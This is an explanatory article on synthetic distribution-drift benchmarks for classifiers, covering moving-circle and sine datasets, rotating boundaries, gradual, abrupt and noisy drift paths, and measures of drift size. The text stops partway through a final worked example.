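# Synthetic benchmarks of gradual, abrupt and noisy distribution drift

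## Drift and the task of predicting for future domains

A classifier is a rule, learned from labelled examples, that assigns a class to each new input. It works as long as new inputs and their labels follow the same patterns as the old ones, but over months or years these patterns often change. Machine-learning researchers call this change drift. They test methods for coping with it both on real records and on synthetic drift benchmarks, which are datasets that change over time according to a rule the researchers wrote. Often such a benchmark consists only of points in the plane and a circle that separates them into two classes, inside and outside. The circle moves or changes its radius from one time period to the next. Three recent benchmarks, Circle-Gradual, Circle-Abrupt and Circle-Noise, are named after three ways such a change can happen.

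### Covariate shift and concept drift

Let x be an input, y its label and t the time. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains*, treat the data of each period as draws from a distribution P(x, y | t). The product rule of probability splits it into two factors:

P(x, y | t) = P(x | t) · P(y | x, t)

The factor P(x | t) is the distribution of inputs at time t. The factor P(y | x, t) is the labelling rule, which gives the probability of each label for a given input at time t. Covariate shift is a change in P(x | t) while the labelling rule stays the same. Concept drift is a change in the labelling rule, whether or not P(x | t) also changes.

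Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, illustrate the difference between covariate shift and concept drift with a reader who wants a program to pick out relevant property news. The reader is looking for a home, so articles on dwelling houses are relevant and articles on holiday homes are not. If the news site hires a new editor, the writing style changes but the same articles stay relevant, which is covariate shift. If the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, the labels swap, which is concept drift even if the articles themselves have not changed.

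In a variant of the same example, a crisis produces more articles on dwelling houses and fewer on holiday homes. This changes the class proportions P(y). Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020) note in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* that where two classes overlap, a change in proportions can also change P(y | x). An ambiguous article is now more likely to be about a dwelling house because more articles are.

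Covariate shift would not harm a classifier that had learned the true labelling rule for every possible input. In practice, a classifier learns the rule only in the regions its training inputs covered, and a shift can move the data outside them. Under concept drift the rule itself changes, so even a perfect copy of the old rule becomes wrong, and collecting more old data does not help. Concept drift is also harder to detect. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* that a change in P(x) is detectable without labels, whereas detecting a change in P(y | x) typically requires them.

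Often both factors change together. If every data point moves the same distance in the same direction, the inputs occupy new regions, and a region that used to belong to one class may now belong to the other. Souza and colleagues see no reason to think such combined changes are rare, although they cite an earlier view that these changes are rare and perhaps impossible to handle. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) also report in *Learning under Concept Drift* that the two occur together in many real applications.

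Terminology for drift varies between papers. Gama and colleagues call a change in P(x) virtual drift and a change in P(y | x) real drift. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, prefer covariate drift and class drift. Lu and colleagues apply "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution, including covariate shift, and note that a growing number of publications do the same. That broad usage is little help in describing a circular class boundary that moves while P(x) stays fixed, because it doesn't specify that only the labelling rule changes.

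### Predicting for domains that do not exist yet

Researchers who study drift over long periods usually divide their data into domains, each covering one time period and treated as a sample from a single distribution. They choose how long each period is. Changes within a long period can go unnoticed, and a short period may contain too few examples to infer its labelling rule. Qin, Wang and Li (2022), in *Generalizing to Evolving Domains with Latent Structure-Aware Sequential Autoencoder*, divide about a century of American school portraits into 34 domains and the hourly records of an Italian electricity company into 30.

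The same paper sets out the task of evolving domain generalization. The training algorithm receives T source domains in chronological order, each with inputs and labels, and must produce a classifier for the next K domains, numbered T + 1 to T + K. It has no access to target labels at any point, or to target inputs during training. In experiments, researchers choose among candidate models using a few validation domains that lie between the source and target domains. He and colleagues describe the targets as arriving in the "near future", which is an important restriction.

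Other papers call the task temporal domain generalization. *FreKoo++* (2026) describes two versions of it. In the ordinary version, the model only has to work on the next domain. In the continuous version, the gaps between domains may vary, and the learner must supply model parameters for any future time.

Ordinary domain generalization also trains on several domains and tests on unseen ones, but it treats them as an unordered collection, such as hospitals or camera types. According to Qin and colleagues, it usually assumes that only P(x) differs between domains. They give the counterexample of a disease whose incidence in some group changes as treatment and prevention improve. Two patients with the same characteristics, ten years apart, then have different chances of being ill. The order of the domains is the only evidence of the direction in which that chance is changing, and pooled training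 ignores that order because it fits one classifier to all source domains together.

### The bounded-step assumption

Without some link between past and future the task has no solution, since any labelling of the target domains would be compatible with the source data. Qin and colleagues supply a link by bounding the change between neighbours. For consecutive domains Dₜ and Dₜ₊₁ they require

0 ≤ d(Dₜ, Dₜ₊₁) ≤ ε

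where d is some measure of distance between distributions. They leave d open and offer the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, as an example.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is a poor choice for a moving circle. If every point has one definite label, then when the boundary passes a point, the old distribution gives positive probability to a label that has zero probability under the new one. The divergence is then infinite, however small the movement. Total variation distance avoids this problem. If the inputs keep their distribution, it equals the probability that a randomly drawn point changes class between one domain and the next. Webb and colleagues trace this quantity to work from 2000 by Bartlett and colleagues, who called it the drift rate.

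Under that reading, if at most 3 percent of points change class at each step, then ε = 0.03. After ten steps, at most 30 percent can have changed class, because at worst the distances add up. A classifier that was perfect on the last source domain and left unchanged would therefore still be at least 70 percent accurate on the tenth target domain. The guarantee weakens with every step, which is why the task is limited to the "near future".

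The bound limits the size of each step but not its direction. A circle that moves back and forth at random in small steps satisfies it, as does one that moves steadily to the right, but a learner can extrapolate only from the steady movement. Methods for evolving domains therefore also make a much stronger assumption, that the sequence follows a pattern which continues after the last source domain. He and colleagues state this assumption explicitly when they refer to "evolving patterns" across the domains.

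A large jump breaks the bound. Choosing ε large enough to cover the jump restores it, but the assumption then permits a jump of that size at every step and rules out very little. Qin and colleagues reversed all labels from the sixth domain onwards in Sine-C, a dataset with 24 domains, and their method did not find a satisfactory decision boundary. They conjecture that the method cannot handle an abrupt change with no continuous pattern behind it, but they did not test this separately. A simpler explanation, that the method had too few examples of the reversed labels, is unlikely because the first half of the domains served as source data, and seven of those twelve domains had reversed labels.

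### What arrives after deployment

In evolving domain generalization, the learner receives no further data after training. Continuous domain adaptation is more lenient, because the learner also gets some unlabelled inputs from the target domains and may adjust to them. Stream learning, the oldest of these research traditions, supplies the labels as well. Gama and colleagues describe its basic loop, in which the model predicts, the true label arrives some time later, and the learner measures the error and updates the model. Researchers often score such systems by prequential evaluation, in which each new example first tests the model and then trains it. Labels can be late, and in some applications they never arrive.

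These differences determine which kinds of drift a system can handle. After an abrupt change, a stream learner makes errors for a while and then recovers. A system that sees only unlabelled inputs can follow covariate shift but cannot detect a change confined to the labelling rule. A system that receives no new data must anticipate the change. Accuracy in one of these settings is therefore not a guide to accuracy in another, even on the same dataset.

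The traditions also make opposite assumptions about drift. Gama and colleagues write that stream learning generally assumes change is unexpected and unpredictable, and Lu and colleagues include "unforeseeable" in their description of concept drift. Evolving domain generalization needs change to be foreseeable. Each assumption suits its setting, since a system that will soon receive labels can adapt to changes it did not predict.

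Qin and colleagues call their setting more challenging but realistic. The claim of realism is only partly convincing. Labels often arrive late, but a classifier in use always receives the inputs it has to classify, and forbidding it to learn from them is stricter than most applications require. A better reason for the restriction is probably that it provides a clean test of extrapolation.

### The names of the drift types

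Drift is gradual when the labelling rule changes a little from each domain to the next, and abrupt when the rule changes all at once and then stays the same. Gama and colleagues give a sensor that slowly wears out as an example of gradual drift, and a replacement sensor with a different calibration as an example of abrupt drift. In recurring drift, an earlier rule comes back, as with fashions or the seasons.

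Noisy drift means that the labelling rule itself fluctuates irregularly from domain to domain. It differs from label noise, where the rule is stable but individual examples are mislabelled. The stream literature has no established category for noisy drift. Gama and colleagues and Souza and colleagues both exclude outliers and one-off random deviations from concept drift, because they hold that a model should ignore them. The closest concept is what Webb and colleagues call blip drift, a short run of examples that follow a different rule, such as an online shop's sales on a single day of heavy discounts. They note that researchers disagree about whether a blip counts as drift. This disagreement matters less when the rule fluctuates in every domain, because there is no stable rule to return to.

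"Gradual" has two meanings, and the confusion is serious. In much of the stream literature, it refers to a period in which two distinct rules coexist and examples come increasingly from the new one. Gama and colleagues give the example of a reader who turns to holiday homes but keeps going back to dwelling houses for a while. *Evaluation for Regression Analyses on Evolving Data Streams* (2025) and Cerqueira and colleagues define the term the same way. These sources all call it incremental drift when a rule passes through intermediate positions, whereas papers on evolving domains call that gradual.

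Suppose the labels depend on a circle whose position changes from left to right. Halfway through an incremental change, the circle is in the middle and every point has one correct label. Halfway through a mixture, the left circle determines the labels of half the examples and the right circle determines the rest. Where the two circles give different labels, both labels are equally likely, so no classifier can expect to get more than half of those points right, a limit that incremental change does not impose.

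Webb and colleagues tried to standardize the terminology with formal definitions. They call drift gradual if the distribution changes by no more than a fixed amount within any interval of a given length, which is close to the bound that Qin and colleagues adopted later. Drift is incremental if the distribution also moves steadily away from the old concept and towards the new one. They call the coexistence of two rules probabilistic drift. Judging by the definitions of 2025 and 2026, their proposal did not become standard. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists more synonyms, including "evolutionary" for gradual, "stepwise" for incremental and "concept shift" for sudden drift. Qin and colleagues, however, use "concept shift" for any change in P(y | x), however slow.

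### Why researchers build drift on purpose

Cerqueira and colleagues observe that in real data it is typically unknown when drift occurred. The size of the drift is no easier to establish, because researchers must infer the labelling rule from a finite sample from each period. The cause may lie in variables that nobody recorded. Qin and colleagues can say only that the labelling rule in their electricity data may change because of the season, the weather or the price.

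This makes failures hard to interpret. If a method does badly on real records, the change may have been too large, too sudden, or of a kind the method was never meant for. Souza and colleagues complain that researchers design methods for incremental or abrupt change and then test them on datasets where it is often unclear which kind is present, if either. Suitable data were also scarce when they wrote. They counted more than 300 stationary classification datasets in the UCI repository, a standard public collection, but found no public repository of reasonable size for real-world streams.

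When a generator produces the data, the drift is known in advance, so researchers can measure a method's error in each unseen domain. One test in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) uses two interleaved crescents of points that turn by 18 degrees from each domain to the next and complete a full circle in 20 domains. The first 15 domains are for training and the last five for testing. The paper's method and an earlier one fitted the training domains equally well, and the earlier one was still accurate one domain ahead, so a test on the next domain alone would have missed the difference between them.

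Synthetic streams let researchers control drift, but Cerqueira and colleagues warn that these streams often combine simplified distributions with unrealistic drift, and that it is unclear whether conclusions from them hold elsewhere. Generators also tend to produce one type of drift at a time, while mixtures of many types are common in reality, according to Gama and colleagues.

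## How circle-based drift generators produce data

A drift generator builds its dataset one domain at a time. For domain t, it draws a batch of inputs from a distribution P(x | t), labels each input by a rule with parameters θₜ, and stores the labeled batch under the number t. It then repeats these steps for domain t + 1, where the input distribution, the rule's parameters, or both may change. The sequence θ₁, θ₂, θ₃, … is the drift path, which the researcher chooses before generating the data.

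The generator usually draws new inputs for each domain, so a learner has to infer how labels change from different points in the same area, rather than by tracking one point's label over time.

### The circle rule

The inputs of a circle generator are points in the plane. Let x and y be the two coordinates of a point (so y is not the label here), let (x₀, y₀) be the centre of a circle and r its radius. Qin and colleagues give the labelling rule as

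(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² ≤ r²

A point (x, y) belongs to one class if it lies inside the circle or on its edge, so that (x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² ≤ r², and to the other class otherwise. The parameters θ = (x₀, y₀, r) are the circle's center and radius, and changing any of them changes the classification rule.

Suppose the circle's centre is at (0.4, 0.5) in one domain and at (0.6, 0.5) in a later one, with a radius of 0.2 in both. A point is inside the circle if its squared distance from the centre is at most 0.04.

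| Point | Squared distance before | Class before | Squared distance after | Class after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.5) | 0.01 | inside | 0.09 | outside |
| (0.5, 0.6) | 0.02 | inside | 0.02 | inside |
| (0.7, 0.6) | 0.10 | outside | 0.02 | inside |

The three points are in the same places, but the circle has moved. It no longer contains one of them and now contains another, so those two have new labels.

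If the inputs are spread evenly over the unit square, the share of points that change class equals the area inside exactly one of the two circles, which is about 15 percent for this move. When a circle of radius r shifts by a small distance d, it gains a crescent of area about 2rd at the front and loses an equal one at the back, so about 4rd of the points change class. A shift of 0.02 changes 1.6 percent of the labels. Ten such shifts in the same direction change slightly less than 16 percent, because a few points near the top and bottom of the circle enter it and then leave again.

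Increasing the radius r from 0.20 to 0.22 adds a ring that holds 2.6 percent of the points, and no point leaves the circle, so the share of points inside rises from 12.6 to 15.2 percent. With evenly spread inputs, changing the radius therefore alters the class proportions, whereas moving the centre does not as long as the circle stays within the square.

With a radius of 0.2, a classifier that always predicts "outside" is right 87 percent of the time. Once the true circle has moved completely clear of its old position, a classifier that still uses the old circle is right only 75 percent of the time, because it misclassifies every point in either circle. A radius of about 0.4 would make the two classes equal in size.

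The rule also fully determines each point's label, so a classifier that used the current circle as its boundary would make no errors, and any errors a method makes come from its estimate of that boundary. With real data, errors can seldom be attributed to the boundary estimate alone.

All these percentages depend on where the inputs fall. If most inputs in a domain lie far from the circle's edge, the edge can move a long way without changing many labels. The same drift path can therefore produce strong drift with one input distribution and almost none with another.

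### Circle and Circle-C

In Circle, the dataset that Qin and colleagues used in 2022 and He and colleagues used again in 2025, the inputs move while the circle that determines the labels stays fixed. The dataset has 30 domains and 3,000 points, or 100 per domain if the domains are equal in size. The inputs come from 30 two-dimensional Gaussian distributions, which are clouds of points, densest in the middle, that sit in different places. In Qin and colleagues' plot of the data, the source domains make up the right half, so the inputs move from right to left over time.

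Circle is a case of covariate shift, as defined in the previous section. A learner sees labelled points in one part of the plane and must then classify points in another. Qin and colleagues group Circle with the datasets that have no concept drift.

Circle can in principle be solved without using time. Three points on the edge of a circle determine the whole circle, so a learner restricted to circular boundaries could estimate x₀, y₀ and r from the source domains and continue the curve to the left. A general-purpose neural network does not have this restriction, so it can learn many boundaries that fit the right half equally well but differ on the left. Circle therefore mostly tests extrapolation in space, and the order of the domains helps by indicating where the next inputs will appear.

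Circle-C adds concept drift, so the boundary changes while the inputs still move. Qin and colleagues describe this change inconsistently. In the main text, they write that the centre and radius both change gradually over time, and they repeat this when they discuss the learned boundaries. In the appendix, they write that they modify x₀ continuously, but they don't mention y₀ or r.

The two descriptions define different learning problems. A learner that has recognized the circle needs to track one number if only x₀ changes, but at least two if the radius changes as well. A changing radius may also give the class proportions a second reason to drift. Neither description gives the starting values or step sizes, so a researcher rebuilding Circle-C from the text would have to guess them.

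Circle-C is also hard to interpret because its inputs and its boundary both move. Each part of the plane receives most of its points from a few neighbouring domains, so a learner that ignores time can fit the source data with a single fixed boundary and encounter few contradictory labels. That boundary joins the arcs that were valid when the inputs were near them. When the learner later fails on the target domains, the cause may be the new location of the inputs, the new position of the circle, or both.

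A fuller design would have four datasets: one where nothing moves, one where only the inputs move, one where only the boundary moves, and one where both move. Only the inputs move in Circle, while both move in Circle-C. The obvious missing case is a moving circle with stationary inputs, which researchers often call a sliding circle when the radius stays constant. It would show how a method performs under concept drift alone. He and colleagues later added variants whose boundary changes gradually, abruptly or irregularly.

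### Sine and Sine-C

Sine uses the same recipe with a different curve. A point belongs to one class if

y ≤ sin(x)

and to the other class if it lies above the curve. The dataset has 2,280 points in 24 domains, an average of 95 per domain. Here the source domains make up the left half of the plot. The inputs again move while the curve stays fixed, so Sine, like Circle, is a case of covariate shift.

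Qin and colleagues state that both coordinates lie between 0 and 1. If so, the boundary between the two classes would be a gently curved line, because between x = 0 and x = 1 (in radians) the sine function covers less than a sixth of a full wave, rising from 0 to 0.84. The range may instead refer to coordinates that the researchers rescaled after labelling. The Gaussian inputs of Circle raise a similar question, because a Gaussian distribution is unbounded and some of its points would normally fall outside any fixed range.

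Sine-C keeps the same curve and reverses all labels from the sixth domain onwards. This is the largest possible jump in the share of points that change class. By comparison, a sliding circle with small steps relabels a percent or two of the points per domain. The reversal is also very simple, since a model that had learned the old rule would only need to swap its predictions.

Sine-C tests whether a method can stop using the rule of the first five domains and continue with the later one. No method has to predict a jump, because the reversal falls within the source period.

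This test is also weaker than it looks because the inputs move. If the domains run from left to right in order, the points with the original labels lie mainly in a strip at the far left. A fixed classifier can then fit both rules by using the original one in that strip and the reversed one everywhere else. The results are consistent with this, as pooled training scored almost the same on Sine and Sine-C. Reversing the labels without moving the inputs would have made pooled training much harder, because about 40 percent of the source examples would have contradicted the others in the same regions.

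### Boundaries and images that turn

Several related generators create drift by rotation instead of sliding. *Foresee What You Will Learn* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses one called rotated Gaussian. All inputs come from a Gaussian distribution centered at the origin, and a straight line divides the two classes. The line turns 12 degrees counterclockwise from each domain to the next.

The inputs keep the same distribution as the line rotates, so this is concept drift without covariate shift, the case that Circle and Circle-C do not cover. If the cloud is perfectly round and the line passes through its centre, 6.7 percent of the points change class at each step, because the old and new lines enclose two opposite wedges of 12 degrees each, or 24 degrees out of 360. After 15 steps the line has turned 180 degrees and is back where it began with the classes swapped, the same complete reversal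 that Sine-C produces in one step.

When the cloud of points is round, one can turn every point around the origin and keep its label instead of turning the line. The cloud looks the same after any rotation, so both procedures give exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels. Zeng and colleagues rely on this when they look for a matrix that maps the points of one domain to the next. The entries of their matrix correspond to angles of about 11.7 and 12.2 degrees, close to the true angle of 12 degrees, which they knew because they had set it themselves.

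In stream learning, the version of this generator for more than two dimensions is the rotating hyperplane. The label depends on whether a weighted sum of the input coordinates,

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_dx_d

exceeds a threshold w₀. Changing the weights tilts the boundary. Changing the threshold shifts it without tilting it, which usually alters the class proportions, much as a new radius does for a circle.

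A rotating chessboard has a more complicated boundary than a circle. Its squares alternate between the two classes, and the board turns while the inputs stay fixed. The pattern moves further at points far from the centre of rotation than at points near it. At a distance of 1, a turn of 12 degrees moves the pattern by about 0.21, which is more than the width of a square if the squares are 0.2 wide. At a distance of 0.1, the same turn moves it by only 0.02. A small, constant change in the angle can therefore cause slow drift in the middle of the board and very fast drift at its edge.

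Rotating the chessboard also produces recurring drift, which doesn't have to be programmed separately. A quarter turn around a corner where four squares meet swaps the two classes everywhere, and a half turn restores the original labels.

Qin and colleagues applied the idea to images by rotating the digits in MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, by a larger angle in each successive domain. Each image appears at only one angle, so a learner cannot compare two versions of it. Both Qin and colleagues and He and colleagues count the rotated dataset among their real-world benchmarks, although the drift applied to the real handwriting is as artificial as that of a moving circle.

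The published description of the angles contains an error. Qin and colleagues write that 19 domains cover the range from 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 15 degrees, but that spacing gives only 13 angles, and 19 domains would end at 270 degrees. Their results also list test angles of 130, 140, 150, 160, 170 and 180 degrees, four of which are not multiples of 15. The true step was almost certainly 10 degrees, which fits all the other details. It gives 19 angles, with ten source domains from 0 to 90 degrees, three validation domains from 100 to 120, and six target domains from 130 to 180. He and colleagues repeat the figure of 15 degrees but also report results at 130 and 140.

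Qin and colleagues class rotated digits as covariate shift, on the view that rotating a digit doesn't change its label. This holds for most digits, but a 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9, and a 9 looks like a 6. The same image may need the label 9 in the first domain and 6 in the last, so the labelling rule changes for part of the data. It is unclear how much this affects the scores, but it probably makes the last few angles harder than the rotation alone would.

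| Generator | What changes between domains | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | location of the inputs | the circle |
| Circle-C | location of the inputs; centre of the circle, and its radius according to the main text | circular shape of the boundary |
| Sine | location of the inputs | the sine curve |
| Sine-C | location of the inputs; all labels reverse once, at domain 6 | position of the curve |
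| Sliding circle | centre of the circle | inputs and radius |
| Rotated Gaussian | angle of a straight boundary | inputs |
| Rotating hyperplane | weights of a linear boundary | inputs |
| Rotating chessboard | angle of the board | inputs |
| Rotated digits | angle of the images | labels of the individual images |

### Drawing the drift path at random

In each of these generators, a person chose a single drift path. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, built a generator that generates a new path for every dataset. It first creates a random structural causal model, a network in which a formula computes each variable from the variables that influence it, plus random noise. It then picks some of the variables as inputs and one as the label, and produces examples by drawing the noise and evaluating the formulas.

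The generator creates drift by changing the strength of some connections over time. A second random network takes the time as input and returns the size of each change. Since a connection may affect the inputs, the label or both, the datasets can contain covariate shift, concept drift, changes in class proportions, or a mixture of these.

Helli and colleagues use millions of these datasets to train a model that predicts the later domains of a new dataset. They test it on 18 fixed datasets, eight of them synthetic. The training and test datasets differ in design largely because training calls for variety, while a test is easier to understand when one known quantity changes. With a circle, a researcher can plot the true boundary next to the learned one and see where they differ, which isn't possible with a network that has dozens of changing connections.

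### Where Circle and Sine come from

Qin et al. and He et al. credit both Circle and Sine to a 2016 paper by Pesaranghader and Viktor, *Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Method for Evolving Data Streams*. The circle rule is older, since a stream called CIRCLES, in which the circle changes, goes back to a 2004 paper on drift detection by João Gama and three co-authors.

The credit is probably more accurate for the labelling rules than for the datasets. A stream doesn't have to be divided into 30 domains, each with its own Gaussian cloud. Qin and colleagues say they rearranged the Sine data and extended them to 24 domains, but they mention no such step for Circle. The moving clouds may come more from research on continuous domain adaptation, such as a 2020 paper by Wang, He and Katabi that Qin and colleagues cite for other reasons.

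The name "circle" covers two nearly opposite constructions. In the stream literature, the circle changes over time, whereas in the Circle dataset of Qin and colleagues, the circle is fixed and the inputs move. Comparing results on a generator from the stream literature with published scores on Circle would therefore mean comparing concept drift with covariate shift.

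## Gradual, abrupt and noisy change as rules for moving the boundary

A labelling rule has parameters, such as the centre of a circle or the angle of a line, and the drift path lists their values in each successive domain. Gradual, abrupt and noisy drift use different formulas for these values. To keep the formulas short, suppose that nothing changes except one parameter θ, which has the value θₜ in domain t.

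### Formulas for the drift path

In the simplest gradual drift, the parameter changes by the same amount v at every step:

θₜ = θ₁ + (t − 1)v

If θ is the horizontal position of a circle's centre, v is the distance the circle slides per domain. The available space limits v. A circle of radius 0.2 that starts at the left edge of the unit square can slide 0.02 per domain for 30 domains, because its centre then moves from 0.20 to 0.78. At 0.03 per domain, it starts to leave the square at domain 22. The class inside the circle then shrinks, so a researcher who wanted to change only the circle's position also changes the class proportions.

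Gradual drift need not have a constant speed v. Even incremental drift, as Webb and colleagues define it, may speed up or slow down on the way to the new concept. The only types of drift they consider inherently predictable are cycles in which something is constant, such as the length of the cycle. A benchmark with constant v is predictable because its designer fixed the speed, and real gradual drift need not be predictable in this way.

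In abrupt drift, the parameter has one value before domain τ and another from τ onwards:

θₜ = a for t < τ
θₜ = b for t ≥ τ

*Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) distinguishes total from partial jumps. In a total jump, the new parameters are independent of the old ones, so the old data contain no information about the new rule. In a partial jump, only part of the rule changes. For example, if a circle keeps its centre but gets a new radius, a learner can still use what it learned about the centre.

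For noisy drift there are two obvious formulas. One adds a fresh deviation to a fixed mean m in every domain:

θₜ = m + sεₜ

Here the εₜ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and s determines the size of the fluctuations. The other formula is a random walk, which adds the random number to the previous position:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + sεₜ

This difference changes the best forecast. With independent draws, deviations don't accumulate, so the best forecast for any future domain is the mean m, which a learner can estimate by averaging all past positions with equal weight. A random walk has no fixed mean, so the best forecast is its latest position. The typical error of that forecast grows with the square root of the number of steps, to about 2.4s after six domains and 3.9s after fifteen.

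In principle, a learner could find out which formula applies by comparing successive changes in the boundary's position. With independent draws, an unusually high position usually precedes a lower one, so successive changes have a correlation of −0.5. In a random walk, the correlation is zero. But 15 source domains provide only 14 changes, and an estimate from so few has a standard error of nearly 0.3, so the source data often won't show which formula applies.

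Fluctuations can also occur on top of a steady movement:

θₜ = θ₁ + (t − 1)v + sεₜ

Extrapolation is then worthwhile if v is large enough, relative to s, for the learner to estimate it from the source domains.

### Two rules that alternate

In stream learning, "gradual" usually means that an old and a new rule coexist for a while, as explained in the first section. The parameter then takes only two values, a and b, and what changes smoothly is the probability αₜ that an example follows the new rule. The distribution at time t is a mixture:

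Pₜ(x, y) = (1 − αₜ) · P_old(x, y) + αₜ · P_new(x, y)

Researchers often let αₜ follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. According to *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series*, many of the stream generators in MOA do this. MOA, short for Massive Online Analysis, is free software for data-stream research from the University of Waikato in New Zealand. A common form of the curve is

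αₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−4(t − t₀)/w))

where t₀ is the midpoint of the transition and w its nominal width. At t₀ both rules are equally likely. The factor 4 makes the curve rise at a rate of 1/w at the midpoint, so a straight line with that slope would go from 0 to 1 in exactly w time steps. The sigmoid itself takes longer. The new rule supplies 12 percent of the examples at t₀ − w/2, 88 percent at t₀ + w/2 and 98 percent at t₀ + w.

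As w shrinks, the sigmoid approaches a step, so a generator can produce abrupt drift from the same formula. The Python library in *stream-learn* (2020) does this with a parameter that controls the sigmoid's steepness. The default value of 999 makes the change practically instantaneous.

A mixture of old and new labelling rules can have the same effect on an old classifier's accuracy as a moving boundary. For example, if a straight boundary through the centre of a round cloud of points ends up 60 degrees from where it started, the old and new rules disagree on a third of the points. If the new rule labels a random share αₜ of the points at time t and the old rule labels the rest, a classifier that keeps the old rule errs on αₜ/3 of all points. It has the same error rate if the boundary rotates smoothly and has covered a fraction αₜ of the 60 degrees. The errors differ only in where they occur.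 Under the mixture they spread over the whole region where the two rules disagree, while under smooth rotation they fill the part of that region next to the old boundary.

The lowest achievable error is very different for the smooth rotation and the mixture, as with the two circles in the first section. Halfway through the rotation, a line at 30 degrees makes no errors, but even the best possible classifier misclassifies 16.7 percent of all points halfway through the mixture.

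Applying the mixture formula to domains instead of streams also requires choosing how often to draw the rule. A stream usually delivers one example per time step, so a random draw between the rules at each step mixes their labels. A domain contains many examples. If the generator draws the rule once for each example, the domain contains contradictory labels. If it draws the rule once for the whole domain, every domain has a clean boundary, but the boundary jumps back and forth between two positions until it stays at the new one. In the second case, a learner that fits each domain separately has no difficulty with any single domain, but it cannot predict which rule the next one will follow.

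### Drift size, duration and path length

The names of the drift types don't indicate how much the distribution changes, but measures proposed by Webb and colleagues do. They define the magnitude of a drift from time t to time u as the distance D(t, u) between the distributions at those two times. Its duration is u − t. To find its path length, they divide this time into short intervals, add up the distances across them, and take the limit as the intervals shrink. The average drift rate is the path length divided by the duration.

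With data in discrete domains, the path length reduces to a finite sum:

D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(T − 1, T)

Webb and colleagues leave the choice of D open and use the Hellinger distance in their own experiments. For a moving boundary with definite labels and fixed inputs, that distance equals the square root of the share of points that change class. This makes it poorly suited to path length, because the total grows without limit as a smooth movement is split into smaller parts. With 100 equal parts, for example, each part changes a hundredth as many labels but has a tenth of the distance, so the parts add up to ten times the whole. Total variation distance, which here equals the share of points that change class, does not have this problem.

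The following values use total variation for a line that turns through a round cloud of points over 30 domains. The values for random paths are averages over many possible paths with normally distributed fluctuations.

| Drift path | Magnitude, domain 1 to 30 | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| Steady turn of 3° per domain | 48% | 48% |
| Single jump of 60° | 33% | 33% |
| Independent fluctuations, standard deviation 20° | 13% | 364% |
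| Random walk, steps with standard deviation 20° | 43% | 257% |

A path length above 100 percent means that points change class more than once on average. Of the four drifts, the independent fluctuations have the smallest magnitude and by far the greatest path length, because the line turns a lot but ends close to where it started. Judged by magnitude alone, they would be the mildest.

Path length and magnitude are equal for the steady turn, but they aren't equal for every steady movement. If a circle of radius 0.2 slides across a unit square of evenly spread points, with its centre moving from 0.2 to 0.8, the small shifts add up to a path length of 48 percent. The magnitude is only 25 percent, the combined area of the first and last circles. Points in the middle enter the circle and leave it again, so they count twice towards the path length and not at all towards the magnitude. Once the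 circle no longer overlaps its starting position, the magnitude stops growing.

Measuring a drift's duration requires a convention for when the drift starts and ends. Cerqueira and colleagues call this duration the drift's width and set it to zero for an abrupt change. Webb and colleagues instead count a change as abrupt if it takes no longer than a maximum that depends on the application. A sigmoid has no definite start or end because αₜ never reaches 0 or 1, so its parameter w is a nominal width that covers only the middle 76 percent of the transition.

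Noisy drift fits these definitions poorly. Webb and colleagues define most of their drift types as transitions between two periods in which the concept is stable, and note that without such periods it is hard to distinguish repeated abrupt drift from one long drift. A boundary that fluctuates in every domain has no stable period, so its path length and the correlation between its successive changes describe it better than a start and an end.

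### Circle-Gradual, Circle-Abrupt and Circle-Noise

He and colleagues introduce their three circle variants in an appendix to test robustness to other kinds of drift. The boundary changes gradually in Circle-Gradual and suddenly "at a certain moment" in Circle-Abrupt. In Circle-Noise, noise makes it fluctuate irregularly. They present the variants as simple imitations of slow, drastic and irregular change in real data. A figure shows the boundary for each variant and for the original Circle.

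This is enough to assign each variant to a drift type but not to reconstruct it. The description omits:

- the starting centre and radius of the circle, and which of them changes
- the step size in Circle-Gradual
- the domain at which Circle-Abrupt jumps, and the size of the jump
- the distribution and size of the fluctuations in Circle-Noise, and whether they are independent or accumulate
- whether the inputs also move between domains, as they do in Circle

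He and colleagues link to a code repository for their paper, which is the natural place to look for these values. The written description alone permits very different datasets, since Circle-Noise could follow any of the formulas for irregular movement given above. The description does make clear that the boundary itself fluctuates, so Circle-Noise is a case of noisy drift, not label noise.

Circle-Gradual seems similar to Circle-C, the older dataset with a gradually changing boundary, but the two are probably not identical. He and colleagues write that they follow earlier work by Qin and colleagues in these experiments, yet the 2022 method averaged 44.8 percent on Circle-C and 53.1 percent on Circle-Gradual. A different training run could explain some of that gap.

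Perhaps the most important missing detail is whether the inputs move. If they do, the variants test covariate shift and concept drift together, as Circle-C does; otherwise they test only concept drift.

### A turning line under steady change

A simple example shows how much the missing values matter. Draw inputs from a cloud that looks the same in every direction and separate the classes by a straight line through its centre. If a classifier's line differs from the true one by an angle of g degrees, up to 180, then

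error = g / 180

The example uses the same split as Circle, with domains 1 to 15 for training and 21 to 30 for testing. All domains are the same size, the inputs never move, and the learner is given the true angle of every source domain. The percentages are calculated from geometry, not taken from a published experiment.

If the boundary line turns 3 degrees per domain, a classifier that keeps using the boundary from domain 15 is 18 degrees off at domain 21 and 45 degrees off at domain 30. Its error averages 17.5 percent over the test domains and reaches 25 percent on the last one.

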